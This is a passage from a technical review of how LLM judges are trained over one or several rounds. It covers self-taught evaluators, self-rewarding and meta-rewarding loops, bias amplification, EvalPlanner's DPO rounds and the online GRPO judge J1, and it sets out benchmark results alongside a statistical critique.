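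This affects how much of the improvement to credit to each round. With Llama's own traces, the first round would have gained only about 5 or 6 points over the seed model. In the second round, the Llama judge trained on Mixtral's traces wrote new ones, and training the seed model on those gave a score of 86.0. The trained Llama was therefore a much better annotator than the untrained one, but some of its skill came from Mixtral. Using Llama throughout might have produced a smaller first gain and a larger second one, or the scores might have levelled off lower.

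### The same loop with human labels

Wang and colleagues also ran the loop on the roughly 10,000 human-annotated examples in HelpSteer2. RewardBench scores over four rounds were 85.6, 86.3, 87.0 and 87.0. The first round produced 10.2 of the 11.6 points gained over the seed model. Again, Chat Hard rose (from 70.0 to 77.2) while Chat fell (from 96.9 to 94.1).

In another run, a judge first trained on HelpSteer2 wrote the traces for the constructed pairs. This run scored 87.0 after one round and 86.6 after two. A single round on a mixture of constructed and human-labeled pairs scored between 83.3 and 85.8, depending on the proportions, and the best mixture nearly matched the second round of the main series.

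NVIDIA's scalar reward model, trained from Llama-3-70B on HelpSteer2, scored 88.8 on RewardBench. It writes no traces, so it doesn't need the loop. Its half-point lead over the five-round judge is within sampling error. It scored much higher than the judge on Reasoning (90.7 against 81.0) but lower on Chat Hard (80.3 against 84.2). The loop offers no clear advantage in this comparison for a developer who already has the labels and needs only a score. The constructed pairs are more useful to a developer without labels.

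### A judge of answers about images

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, applied a similar loop to a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. They started from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and about 100,000 questions about images, and used two methods to construct pairs without human preference labels:

- For captions and other long answers, the model writes an answer and then plants errors in another one, such as a wrong color or number.
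- For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common one becomes the better answer and a randomly chosen different one becomes the worse.

The judge then compares each pair in both orders, and only pairs that it gets right both times enter the training set. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues continue from the previous round's judge. They report accuracy on two benchmarks, with selected domains shown here in percent:

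| Round | VL-RewardBench | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Multimodal RewardBench | Visual questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 38.3 | 29.7 | 30.4 | 54.9 | 49.9 | 56.5 | 31.7 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 39.8 | 36.2 | 59.6 | 51.9 | 65.1 | 28.9 |
| 2 | 52.1 | 45.3 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 52.1 | 69.3 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 61.2 | 53.8 | 70.1 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 53.8 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 59.6 | 53.9 | 68.9 | 32.9 |

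Lin and colleagues summarize this as an average relative improvement of 10% in the first round and 3% in each later one. In percentage points, the average of the two benchmarks rose by 4.5 in the first round, then changed by +3.6, −0.8 and +2.6 in the next three. The first round accounted for a little less than half of the total gain, a smaller share than in the text judge's RewardBench series.

Four rounds of training raised the judge's score on Multimodal RewardBench from 49.9% to 53.9%. Guessing would score about 50%. The benchmark has 5,211 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the gains of 0.2 and 0.1 points in rounds two and four are negligible.

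Progress also varied widely between domains. Accuracy on visual questions rose by 12 points, most of it in the first round, while accuracy on safety barely changed, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the lack of harmful content in the constructed pairs. Hallucination scores fell by 10 points in round three before mostly recovering, although they describe the gains in that domain as monotonic. Results also differed by image source within a single domain. In the general category of Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy on correctness rose from 54% to 64% for one source and fell from 58% to 52% for another with more varied images.

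Their data confirm the expectation that a better judge yields a larger training set. The share of pairs that passed the filter rose from 19% with the seed model to 43% by round four. A judge that guessed at random in each order would pass 25% of the time, so the seed model's low rate probably reflects a strong preference for one position. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, Lin and colleagues preferred the reasoning from later rounds in 55% of cases (11 examples) and from early rounds in 10% (2 examples). This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

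For short-answer questions, Lin and colleagues also tried using the original dataset's correct answers to pair responses. Majority voting did better, by 8.6% on the reasoning questions in VL-RewardBench and 9.5% on visual questions. One reason is that more of the majority-vote pairs survived the filter. When they cut the majority-vote data down to the same size, its advantage shrank but didn't disappear. They suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons, such as style. It can, but bad reasoning can pass either filter, so this doesn't explain why majority voting did better. Another possibility is that majority voting selects pairs in which the better answer is one the model already favors, and these may be easier for a weak judge to learn from.

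### Loops in which the model supplies the labels

The loops above use a signal other than the judge's own verdict to decide which traces to keep, but self-rewarding loops have no such check. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO on its highest- and lowest-scored answers. The main aim is a better policy, but the same model is also the judge, so its judging accuracy can change from round to round.

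In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities in Llama 2 70B. Before the loop began, they taught the model to judge using 1,630 example judgments. An earlier version of the model had written these, and they kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. This amounts to one round of the judge training described in earlier sections, and it raised accuracy on held-out human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Accuracy then rose to 80.4% after one round of self-rewarding and 81.7% after two.

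These two later gains are too small to be sure of. The test set contains 541 ranked answers to about 190 prompts, or roughly 500 pairs, so one standard error is about 1.8 points. The gains could still be real. The self-rewarding rounds contain no judgments to learn from, but Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows judging instructions better.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* left the judge to improve as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trained it directly by giving the model a third role. As a meta-judge, the model compared two of its own judgments and picked the better one. These choices provided DPO pairs for judging, alongside the usual pairs of answers. The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for four rounds, with judge training only in the first two.

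| Loop | Measure | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Judge: accuracy on human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 | | |
| | Policy: win rate (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | | |
| | Policy: answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | | |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Judge: agreement with people (%) | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
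| | Judge: agreement with GPT-4 (%) | 51.5 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| | Policy: length-controlled win rate (%) | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| | Policy: answer length (characters) | 1,943 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,003 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled version corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

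In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, the policy's win rate rose by 14 points while the judge's agreement with people ended almost exactly where it began. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose by 6 points, but that comparison used only 170 pairs, so the standard error of each score is nearly 4 points. A policy's progress is therefore poor evidence that its judge has improved. The win rates also don't come from repeating the same training procedure, because the settings that favor shorter answers became stricter over the four rounds and the chosen checkpoint varied from the sixth epoch (pass over the data) to the second.

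The survey by Silva and colleagues describes Self-Rationalization, another method that trains the judge on pairs of its own judgments. Its developers choose the better judgment in each pair using a known correct score, a meta-judge or a majority vote. They report a 62% win rate for the trained judge's written reasons, but a judge can write better reasons without giving better verdicts.

### Biases that grow from round to round

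When a model supplies its own labels, a small preference in one round can become a larger one in the next. For example, the meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score in 63% of cases before training and in 98% after one round. DPO then trained the judge to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 over two rounds. As scores bunch near the maximum, it becomes harder to tell good answers from better ones.

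The meta-judge's position bias grew as well. When two judgments gave the same score, it picked the first one 48% of the time before training and 88% after one round. The researchers had presented judgments in both orders and reweighted the results to prevent this, but they still blame position bias for the lack of further improvement in the third round.

A simplified version of self-rewarding shows how this amplification works. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a loop in which a model's reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already gives it. If training fits this reward exactly, with the previous round's model $\pi_t$ as the reference, then for any two answers $y$ and $y'$

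$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid x)}=\left(\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

Each round squares the odds, so with two possible answers, a model that starts with a 60% preference for one moves to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This helps if the preferred answer is right and hurts equally if it is wrong. It is the same sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe, repeated without any outside check.

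Longer answers are the most familiar result. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, average answer length more than doubled over two rounds, which they note may account for part of the higher win rate. External labels don't necessarily prevent this growth. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a separate reward model scored the answers, but without a length penalty they still grew to about 5,600 characters by round three, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate in that round was 12%, far below the raw win rate.

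Small models can also get worse at the tasks themselves. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran two rounds of self-rewarding on a Llama-2 model with about 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 49.4% to 48.0% and then to 40.1%. When an external reward model with access to the correct answers supplied the labels, accuracy rose to 58.9% and then 59.4%. So the decline came from poor labels rather than repetition itself. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), which used the same prompts every round, the policy's win rate also fell in the third round.

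Wang, He and colleagues traced the problem to unstable rankings. These small models were poor at scoring answers in words, so the loop ranked five answers to each prompt by their implicit DPO reward, which measures how much more probable training has made each answer. The researchers compared each Llama-3 model's rankings with those of its predecessor, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. With ordinary self-rewarding, the correlation was −0.22 after the first round and −0.08 after the second, which means the model reversed its earlier preferences slightly more often than it kept them.

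Their remedy, also called CREAM, relies less on the labels when successive models rank the answers differently. If $C$ is the average share of answer pairs that both models rank the same way, the new loss gives weight $C$ to the usual DPO loss and $1-C$ to the loss with chosen and rejected answers swapped. At $C=0.5$, the loss trains the model to prefer neither answer. With CREAM, the Llama-3 policy improved in both rounds, from 80.2% to 81.7% and then 83.4%, while ordinary self-rewarding ended at 80.7%. The correlation between successive rankings rose to 0.46 and then 0.84. That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that changes less in each round will rank answers more like its predecessor. The judge's accuracy, measured on RewardBench and on the loop's own data, was higher than with ordinary self-rewarding but still no better than about 70%.

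In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict within a single model. They compared Mistral-7B's verdicts as a judge with the preferences implied by its DPO reward. On newly generated pairs, the two disagreed 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of the time over three rounds, about as often as they would by chance. Training had pushed the model's answers in a direction that its own judgments did not support, and further rounds did not reduce the disagreement.

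Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement between the two signals and trained with DPO only on pairs where they agreed. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the judge's RewardBench accuracy rose from round to round with the penalty and gradually fell without it. Requiring agreement still cannot correct errors that both signals share. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which has a model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution, trains the model on selected examples of good judgments before the first self-rewarding round.

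### What a rising series cannot show

A before-and-after score comparison reflects everything that changes between rounds. In the vision-language series, the training set also more than doubled. A developer can't tell from the scores which change was worth making, or whether a longer first round would have produced the same result.

Choosing when to stop training based on benchmark scores can inflate the final score. Lin and colleagues stopped once scores leveled off on the same two benchmarks they used to report results. Suppose five rounds produced equally good judges whose scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The best of the five would still beat their average by about 0.7 points, more than either of the last two steps in the Self-Taught Evaluators series. Repeated runs would show how large this chance variation is, but these series report one run per round.

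Scores that stay flat across rounds are also ambiguous. The judge may have learned all it can from its data, the pairs may be too easy, the filter may let through too much bad reasoning, or gains in one category may cancel losses in another. To isolate the value of a second round, a developer would need to train two judges from the same seed model, on the same pairs and for the same number of updates. One would learn only from the seed model's traces, while the other would switch to fresh traces halfway through.

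## Controlled comparisons of one training round with several

The closest published experiment to that test comes from Saha and colleagues at Meta, who trained one version of their judge, EvalPlanner, with two rounds of DPO and another with a single round on the same questions. The two-round version scored 93.9% on RewardBench and the one-round version 92.5%. This is the most direct evidence that a second round improves a judge, but the two runs also differed in ways unrelated to fresh traces, and some changes within a single round produced gains just as large.

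### How EvalPlanner works

An EvalPlanner trace has a plan, an execution and a verdict. The model writes the plan after reading only the user's question, so that the plan contains criteria and no evaluation. For one coding question, the plan listed test cases to try, including malformed inputs. The model then reads both answers, works through the plan and gives its verdict. Training goes as follows:

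1. *Collecting pairs.* The pool has 21,729 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. Of these, 17,588 come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 4,141 from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The WildChat answers are the ones constructed for Self-Taught Evaluators.
2. *Sampling from the seed model.* For 5,000 questions, half from each source, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes forty traces each (five plans, eight executions per plan).
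3. *Supervised training.* The model learns the format from one randomly chosen correct trace per question.
4. *First DPO round.* The supervised model trains on pairs of correct and incorrect traces for the same 5,000 questions.
5. *Second DPO round.* The updated model writes new plans and executions for the remaining 16,729 questions, and DPO continues from its weights.

In Saha and colleagues' formula for building preference pairs, both traces in a pair share a plan. The plan's probability then cancels out of the DPO loss, so DPO directly trains only the execution and the verdict. If the formula is accurate, DPO improves the plans only indirectly, through weights that planning and execution share. However, Saha and colleagues also describe the pairs as varying in their plans, in which case the plans' probabilities would not cancel.

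### One DPO round against two

Saha and colleagues published three scores that bear on the number of rounds, all of them overall accuracy on RewardBench:

| Source of the traces | 5,000 questions | All 21,729 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| Seed model, then updated model | No score | 93.9 |

Adding the other 16,729 questions to a single round gained 0.2 points, while adding them in a second round, with traces from the updated model, gained 1.6. Saha and colleagues credit the combination of new questions and new traces. The comparison lacks a second round with new traces but no new questions, which would show whether new traces are enough on their own. A developer who has run out of labeled pairs would face this case, and it is also the one where there is the least theoretical reason to expect a gain.

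The two-round judge's 1.4-point advantage over the one-round judge on all the questions is probably larger than the benchmark's sampling error. By the same formula as before, the two-round judge's score has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The gap between the judges is about two of its own standard errors if their mistakes are independent, and about three if exactly one judge is right on 6% of the prompts. But Saha and colleagues trained each version only once, so we don't know how much its score would change with a different random seed. The benchmark, by Lambert and colleagues, also leaves little room for higher scores, and Stanford's AIMS catalogue of benchmarks marks it as saturated.

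The table below compares the two runs on all 21,729 questions.

| Setting | One round | Two rounds | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | All 21,729 | 5,000, then 16,729 | Yes |
| Share from WildChat | 81% throughout | 50%, then 90% | No |
| Source of the traces | Seed model | Seed model, then updated model | No |
| DPO updates | Up to 1,000 | Up to 2,000 | No |
| DPO reference model | Fixed | Reset between rounds | No |
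| Checkpoints to choose from | Up to 10 | Up to 10, twice | No |

Of these differences, the cap on updates may matter most, because it is the same for every DPO run regardless of dataset size. At 64 pairs per update, for example, 1,000 updates would cover about 13 pairs per question in the 5,000-question run but only three in the full one. The single round on all the questions may therefore have stopped too early to benefit from them, which would explain why quadrupling the questions helped so little. The cap would make no difference if validation accuracy peaked before training reached it.

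Resetting the reference model also lets the second round move further from the seed model, much as halving $\beta$ would in a single round. A single round with a smaller $\beta$ and a higher cap would have been a fairer baseline.

The order of the questions could also matter, since the last questions used to train the two-round judge came almost entirely from WildChat. In a separate experiment with 2,500 questions from a single source, training on WildChat led to a higher Chat Hard score than training on MATH (82.9 against 79.8) but a lower Reasoning score (89.3 against 93.4). Category scores for the one-round judge would show whether the second round's advantage is mainly in Chat Hard, where many rejected answers resemble the constructed ones.

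An 8-billion-parameter version of EvalPlanner gives some reason to suspect so. Over the whole training recipe, its Chat Hard score rose from 46.1 to 84.0, while its Chat score fell from 92.7 to 85.5.

### What the earlier stages gained

Most of EvalPlanner's improvement came before the second DPO round. The seed model scored 84.0, the judge scored 92.3 after supervised training and one DPO round, and the final judge scored 93.9. The second round therefore added 1.6 of the 9.9 points gained.

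Saha and colleagues measured the effects of supervised training and DPO separately only in a smaller experiment on 2,500 MATH questions. Supervised training raised the score from 84.0 to 86.8, and DPO raised it to 90.5. A model trained to give verdicts without reasoning scored 86.2, so supervised training on reasoning added little by itself.

In the same small experiment, sampling more traces per question raised the judge's score within one round. The judge scored 88.8 with 12 traces (3 plans with 4 executions each), 89.3 with 20, and 90.5 with 40. The 1.7-point gain from 12 traces to 40 is slightly larger than the gain from the second round, although gains are easier to make at 89% than at 92%. Using 5,000 questions from both sources instead of 2,500 from MATH added another 1.8 points.

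Other benchmarks show the effect of the whole recipe but not of each round. Saha and colleagues trained judges from two seed models:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-70B, before | After | Llama-3.3-70B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.0 | 93.9 | 85.4 | 93.8 |
| RM-Bench | 64.9 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 82.1 |
| FollowBenchEval | 44.4 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 65.4 |
| JudgeBench | 50.3 | 50.9 | 48.6 | 56.6 |
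| PPE | No score | 66.9 | 65.8 | 67.9 |

FollowBenchEval is their own set of 205 answer pairs. In each pair, only one answer meets every constraint in the request. They report consistent accuracy on FollowBenchEval and JudgeBench.

The gains on RM-Bench are large, including on its hard cases, but on JudgeBench all the training combined added only 0.6 points to Llama-3.1-70B, far less than the sampling error on 350 pairs. Saha and colleagues used the same seed model to compare one round with two, so the second round's benefit on RewardBench may not carry over to harder pairs. On PPE, Llama-3.3-70B improved from 65.7 to 70.2 on answers that a machine can check but slipped from 65.9 to 65.6 on human votes.

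### Judges trained in one round

A developer could also put the effort of a second round into collecting more data for the first. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, training SFR-Judge once on 680,000 examples. Salesforce built SFR-Judge from Llama 3 and Mistral NeMo in three sizes, with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. The training covers pairwise comparison, rating a single answer, and yes-or-no classification. Some DPO pairs contain full critiques, some contain only verdicts, and others have the model work backwards from a judgment to the answers it describes.

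Wang, Xu and colleagues report that their judge had the best result on 10 of 13 benchmarks. *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, a 2025 survey, puts the judge's average accuracy on pairwise comparisons at about 81%. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 92.7 on RewardBench, according to the comparison by Saha and colleagues. That version and EvalPlanner are both based on Llama 3.1 70B but were trained on different data.

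EvalPlanner scored 92.3 after one round on 5,000 questions, and SFR-Judge scored only 0.4 points higher with 136 times as many examples. This favors the second round, which gained more from far fewer examples. But SFR-Judge also learned to rate and classify, which RewardBench doesn't test, and its Reasoning score of 97.6 was higher than EvalPlanner's 95.5.

Results from smaller judges are less favorable to extra rounds. *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* (Andrei, 2024) describes the judge developer Atla's own comparison of three judges trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using supervised learning, DPO and a loss that combines the two. The combined loss scored highest on RewardBench, at 81.96%. Its scores for individual answers also correlated best with the reference scores, averaging 0.49 against 0.43 for each of the other losses. DPO alone did best on PreferenceCollection,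 at 98.89%. On BiGGen-Bench, which differed from the training data, the combined loss scored slightly below the untrained model.

The 8-billion-parameter EvalPlanner, which starts from the same model, scored 83.0. The one-point difference is within sampling error, even though EvalPlanner's full recipe includes a second DPO round and written plans. The training data differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rounds, but it does show that a single round with a well-chosen loss can score nearly as well.

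The choice of loss mattered more in Atla's experiments than a second round did in EvalPlanner's. Andrei also reports that a 70-billion-parameter judge with supervised training alone did worse overall than the Llama model it came from. The judge improved on data like its training set but got worse elsewhere. Atla's team preferred the original model's writing in five of six critique tasks. Atla again concentrated on the data for its later judge, and *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes separate experiments to decide whether each dataset belonged in the mixture. In that mixture, 70% of the pairs contained critiques and 30% only verdicts.

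Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed single-round ablations in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, the conference version of their paper on the judge Con-J. They had about 120,000 human-labeled pairs for text creation and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. Every version below starts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and the scores are accuracy in percent.

| Version | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
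|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Supervised training only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| DPO without the supervised term | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| Verdicts without reasoning | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Full recipe | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Using the true and false hints described earlier added 11.1 points on text creation, 7.6 on mathematics and 1.9 on code. One of the main reasons for a second round is to reach pairs where the seed model never finds the right verdict, and hints make those pairs usable in the first round. However, the model is told which answer to defend before it writes its reasoning, so the reasoning may be a rationalization.

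The result for verdicts without reasoning weakens the case for resampling traces, because if a judge does equally well without writing any reasoning, better traces can't raise its accuracy much. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers in their data already contain the reasoning a judge needs. But reasoning did protect against bias. When they trained on pairs in which the better answer always had extra padding, Con-J was right on 58.7% of test pairs where the better answer wasn't the longer one, compared with 47.1% without reasoning. A second round might therefore make a judge more robust to bias even if its ordinary test scores barely change.

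In another experiment, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade correct traces on mathematics problems, then trained one judge on 3,181 traces with top marks and another on 3,181 with lower marks. The first judge reached 67.6% accuracy and the second 64.3%. This supports the claim that better traces make a better judge, which is the main argument for sampling again. However, traces with top marks may come disproportionately from easier or clearer problems, so the choice of problems could account for part of the difference.

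Ye and colleagues also released a version of Con-J trained for one round on about 80,000 public preference pairs. It averages 86.5 across the four RewardBench categories, up from 69.7 for Qwen2-7B before this training. The 8-billion-parameter EvalPlanner rose from 69.5 to 83.0. The base models differ, but a larger set of preference labels seems at least as useful to a small judge as a second round of training on constructed pairs.

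### Evidence from 2026

Recent work on judges has mostly added different stages of training instead of repeating one. *FairJudge* (2026), for instance, uses supervised training, then DPO, then GRPO. Removing either of the last two stages generally lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference labels, but supervised training contributed the most. Because each stage has its own loss and purpose, the result provides little evidence about running DPO twice.

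The 2026 experiments that vary the number of rounds train other kinds of model, but they are useful here because they change some of the settings that EvalPlanner left unmatched. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a policy trained with ordinary iterative DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% in round two, then fell to 23.4% in round three. The third round reached 31.6% when the reference model was an average of the earlier models, and 38.8% when the weights for that average were learned. The choice of reference model changed the third-round result by up to 15 points and determined whether a further round helped or hurt.

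It also matters which weights each round starts from. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests whether repeated training exaggerates a personality trait in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When each DPO cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, a "bliss" trait grew strongly, though a misaligned persona hardly changed. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the two traits tested that way, "lucky" and "misanthropy", didn't grow. The two sets of runs used different traits, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the expectation that later rounds have more effect when weight changes accumulate. Part of that effect may simply come from extra training.

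*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a longer series, with up to six DPO rounds on a model that turns another model's internal activations into text. Training stopped once the validation gains became small, and the final checkpoint was chosen by validation score because the last round was not automatically the best. The paper also includes a control that EvalPlanner lacks for its second round, supervised training on the chosen outputs alone. This control gained very little and DPO gained much more, so good examples were not enough without bad ones for contrast.

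### A fully matched test

No published experiment appears to have isolated the source of the traces for a judge. Swamy and colleagues came close for a policy with their second DPO pass on fresh or old summaries. The equivalent for a judge would have four steps:

1. Train a judge on half the questions with one round of supervised training and DPO, and save its weights.
2. For each question in the other half, draw 40 traces from the seed model and 40 from the trained judge.
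3. Build two DPO datasets, one from each set of traces, with the same number of pairs per question.
4. Continue training from the saved weights twice, once on each dataset. Use the same reference model, $\beta$, learning-rate schedule, question order and number of updates, and compare the two judges after the last update.

Both judges in this design get a second stage of training on new questions with a reset reference model, and they differ only in which model wrote the traces. If they score the same, EvalPlanner's extra 1.4 points probably came from longer training, the reset reference or the order of the questions, and a developer could sample all the traces at the start. If the judge with fresh traces scores higher, the difference shows how much sampling again improves the score. Repeating steps 2 to 4 on the first half of the questions would supply the result missing from EvalPlanner's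 comparison.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a simpler design for a vision-language model. It splits a preference dataset into three parts, trains on them in successive rounds, and compares the result with one round on the whole dataset. Both use the same total amount of data. The comparison can show whether the whole procedure helps, but it can't separate the effect of fresh samples from that of resetting the reference model.

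Step 3 is difficult because the trained judge makes fewer mistakes than the seed model, so some questions will yield DPO pairs from only one model's traces. Restricting both datasets to questions that yield pairs from both models keeps the comparison controlled, but it removes the hard questions that only the trained judge can solve, which are a large part of the case for iterating. A developer could run the test with and without this restriction. Another option is to follow the baselines in *J4R* (2025), where a question became a training example without reasoning if all 20 sampled traces gave the same verdict. This keeps every question in the dataset, although the share of examples without reasoning may differ between the two judges.

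The test also needs repeated runs. If a judge's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across random seeds, the difference between one run of each kind has a standard error of 0.7 points, and the test would probably miss a real effect of that size. Eight runs of each kind would reduce the standard error to 0.25 points. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares ways of choosing prompts for online DPO, reports means and variances over several seeds. Eight runs of each kind would be practical with an 8-billion-parameter judge. If the small judges show a difference, it could then be checked at 70 billion parameters.

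More runs don't reduce the error from a limited set of test questions. For that, the developer needs larger benchmarks and a paired test such as McNemar's, which counts only the questions that exactly one of two judges gets right. If exactly one of EvalPlanner's two versions were right on 179 of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, a gap of 1.4 points would mean that one version got about 110 of those prompts right and the other about 69. Two equally good judges would produce a split that uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

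*LLMAdBench* (2026) trains a Qwen3-8B judge of advertising in chatbot answers in a single DPO run on about 23,500 examples. It compares this judge with eight leading models using McNemar's test, corrected for multiple comparisons. It fixes the checkpoint at the fifth pass over the data and splits the questions into training and test sets before adding copies with the answers swapped, so no question appears in both sets.

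## Comparisons with online reinforcement learning

EvalPlanner refreshes its traces once, between its two DPO rounds. If the second round helped because its traces were fresh, a developer could go further and generate new ones at every weight update. In 2025, Meta researchers, some of whom had worked on EvalPlanner, did this to train a judge called J1, using EvalPlanner's training pairs and base models. J1 beats EvalPlanner by a wide margin at 8 billion parameters and by a small one at 70 billion.

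### GRPO for a judge

J1 uses GRPO, which works on a whole group of traces at once instead of on pairs. With the question about the French pub, one training step goes as follows:

1. *Sampling.* The current judge writes a group of traces for the question, say eight.
2. *Reward.* A script gives 1 to each trace whose verdict matches the label and 0 to the rest. Suppose five are correct.
3. *Comparison.* The script subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.625, from each trace's reward. The result is the trace's advantage: +0.375 for each correct trace and −0.625 for each wrong one.
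4. *Update.* The trainer makes traces with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The updated judge then writes the next group.

In symbols, if trace $y_i$ in a group of $K$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage and the direction of the update are

$$A_i=r_i-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}r_j,\qquad \Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Most implementations add a penalty for drifting from a reference model. GRPO also has a clipping rule for making several updates on one group, but Lanchantin and colleagues avoid doing this. They point out that a proof for PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older algorithm behind GRPO, covers slightly stale samples but doesn't apply to GRPO.

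If a share $q$ of the $K$ traces is correct, the positive advantages add up to $Kq(1-q)$. For eight traces, this is 2 when half are correct, 0.875 when seven are, and 0 when all are. A question that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong therefore gives it no training signal. DPO also has too little to train on when the judge makes few mistakes, and fresh sampling doesn't solve this. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, dealt with the problem by running their judge eight times on each candidate question and keeping only the questions it got right two to six times.

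The reward has the same weakness as a rejection-sampling filter, since a guess still earns it half the time.

### J1 against EvalPlanner

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses EvalPlanner's synthetic pairs to make the comparison fair. Its rounded question counts don't quite match EvalPlanner's (about 5,000 from MATH, against 4,141), so the two sets may differ slightly. Both methods use the same base model at each size. Scores are accuracy in percent, and the last two rows use consistent accuracy.

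| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| PPE, human votes | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
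| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

PPE Correctness is the half of PPE with machine-checkable answers.

At 8 billion parameters, EvalPlanner's full recipe added 13.5 points on RewardBench but left the judge slightly below its untrained base on JudgeBench and on both halves of PPE. J1 improved on all six rows. Its 11.8-point lead on JudgeBench is more than three standard errors, even with only 350 pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues report four versions of the 8B J1 judge with different rewards or prompts, and all four beat EvalPlanner on every row except FollowBenchEval, where one fell to 42.0.

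The 70B results are much closer. J1's leads on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are about 12 and 8 pairs, each less than one standard error if the two judges' mistakes are independent. The RM-Bench gap is even smaller. EvalPlanner leads on RewardBench, even though Whitehouse and colleagues gave J1 an advantage there by choosing its checkpoints by their RewardBench scores. Only PPE Correctness, with 12,700 pairs, is large enough to separate the two judges. J1's 2.7-point lead on that test would still be about two standard errors if results for all pairs from the same prompt were perfectly correlated. EvalPlanner gained 4.5 points over the base model on PPE Correctness, compared with J1's 7.2, and 12.6 points on RM-Bench, compared with J1's 13.2.

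A weak seed model's traces may become outdated sooner than a strong one's, which would explain why online training helped the small judge more. Nobody has tested this, and the two recipes differ in other ways. J1 skips the supervised stage and starts with GRPO. Its loss is also different, so J1's lead reflects the combined effect of GRPO and fresh samples. The prompt seems to matter little, since J1 8B scored close to its usual results with an EvalPlanner-style prompt that asks for a plan first (85.8 on RewardBench and 44.3 on JudgeBench).

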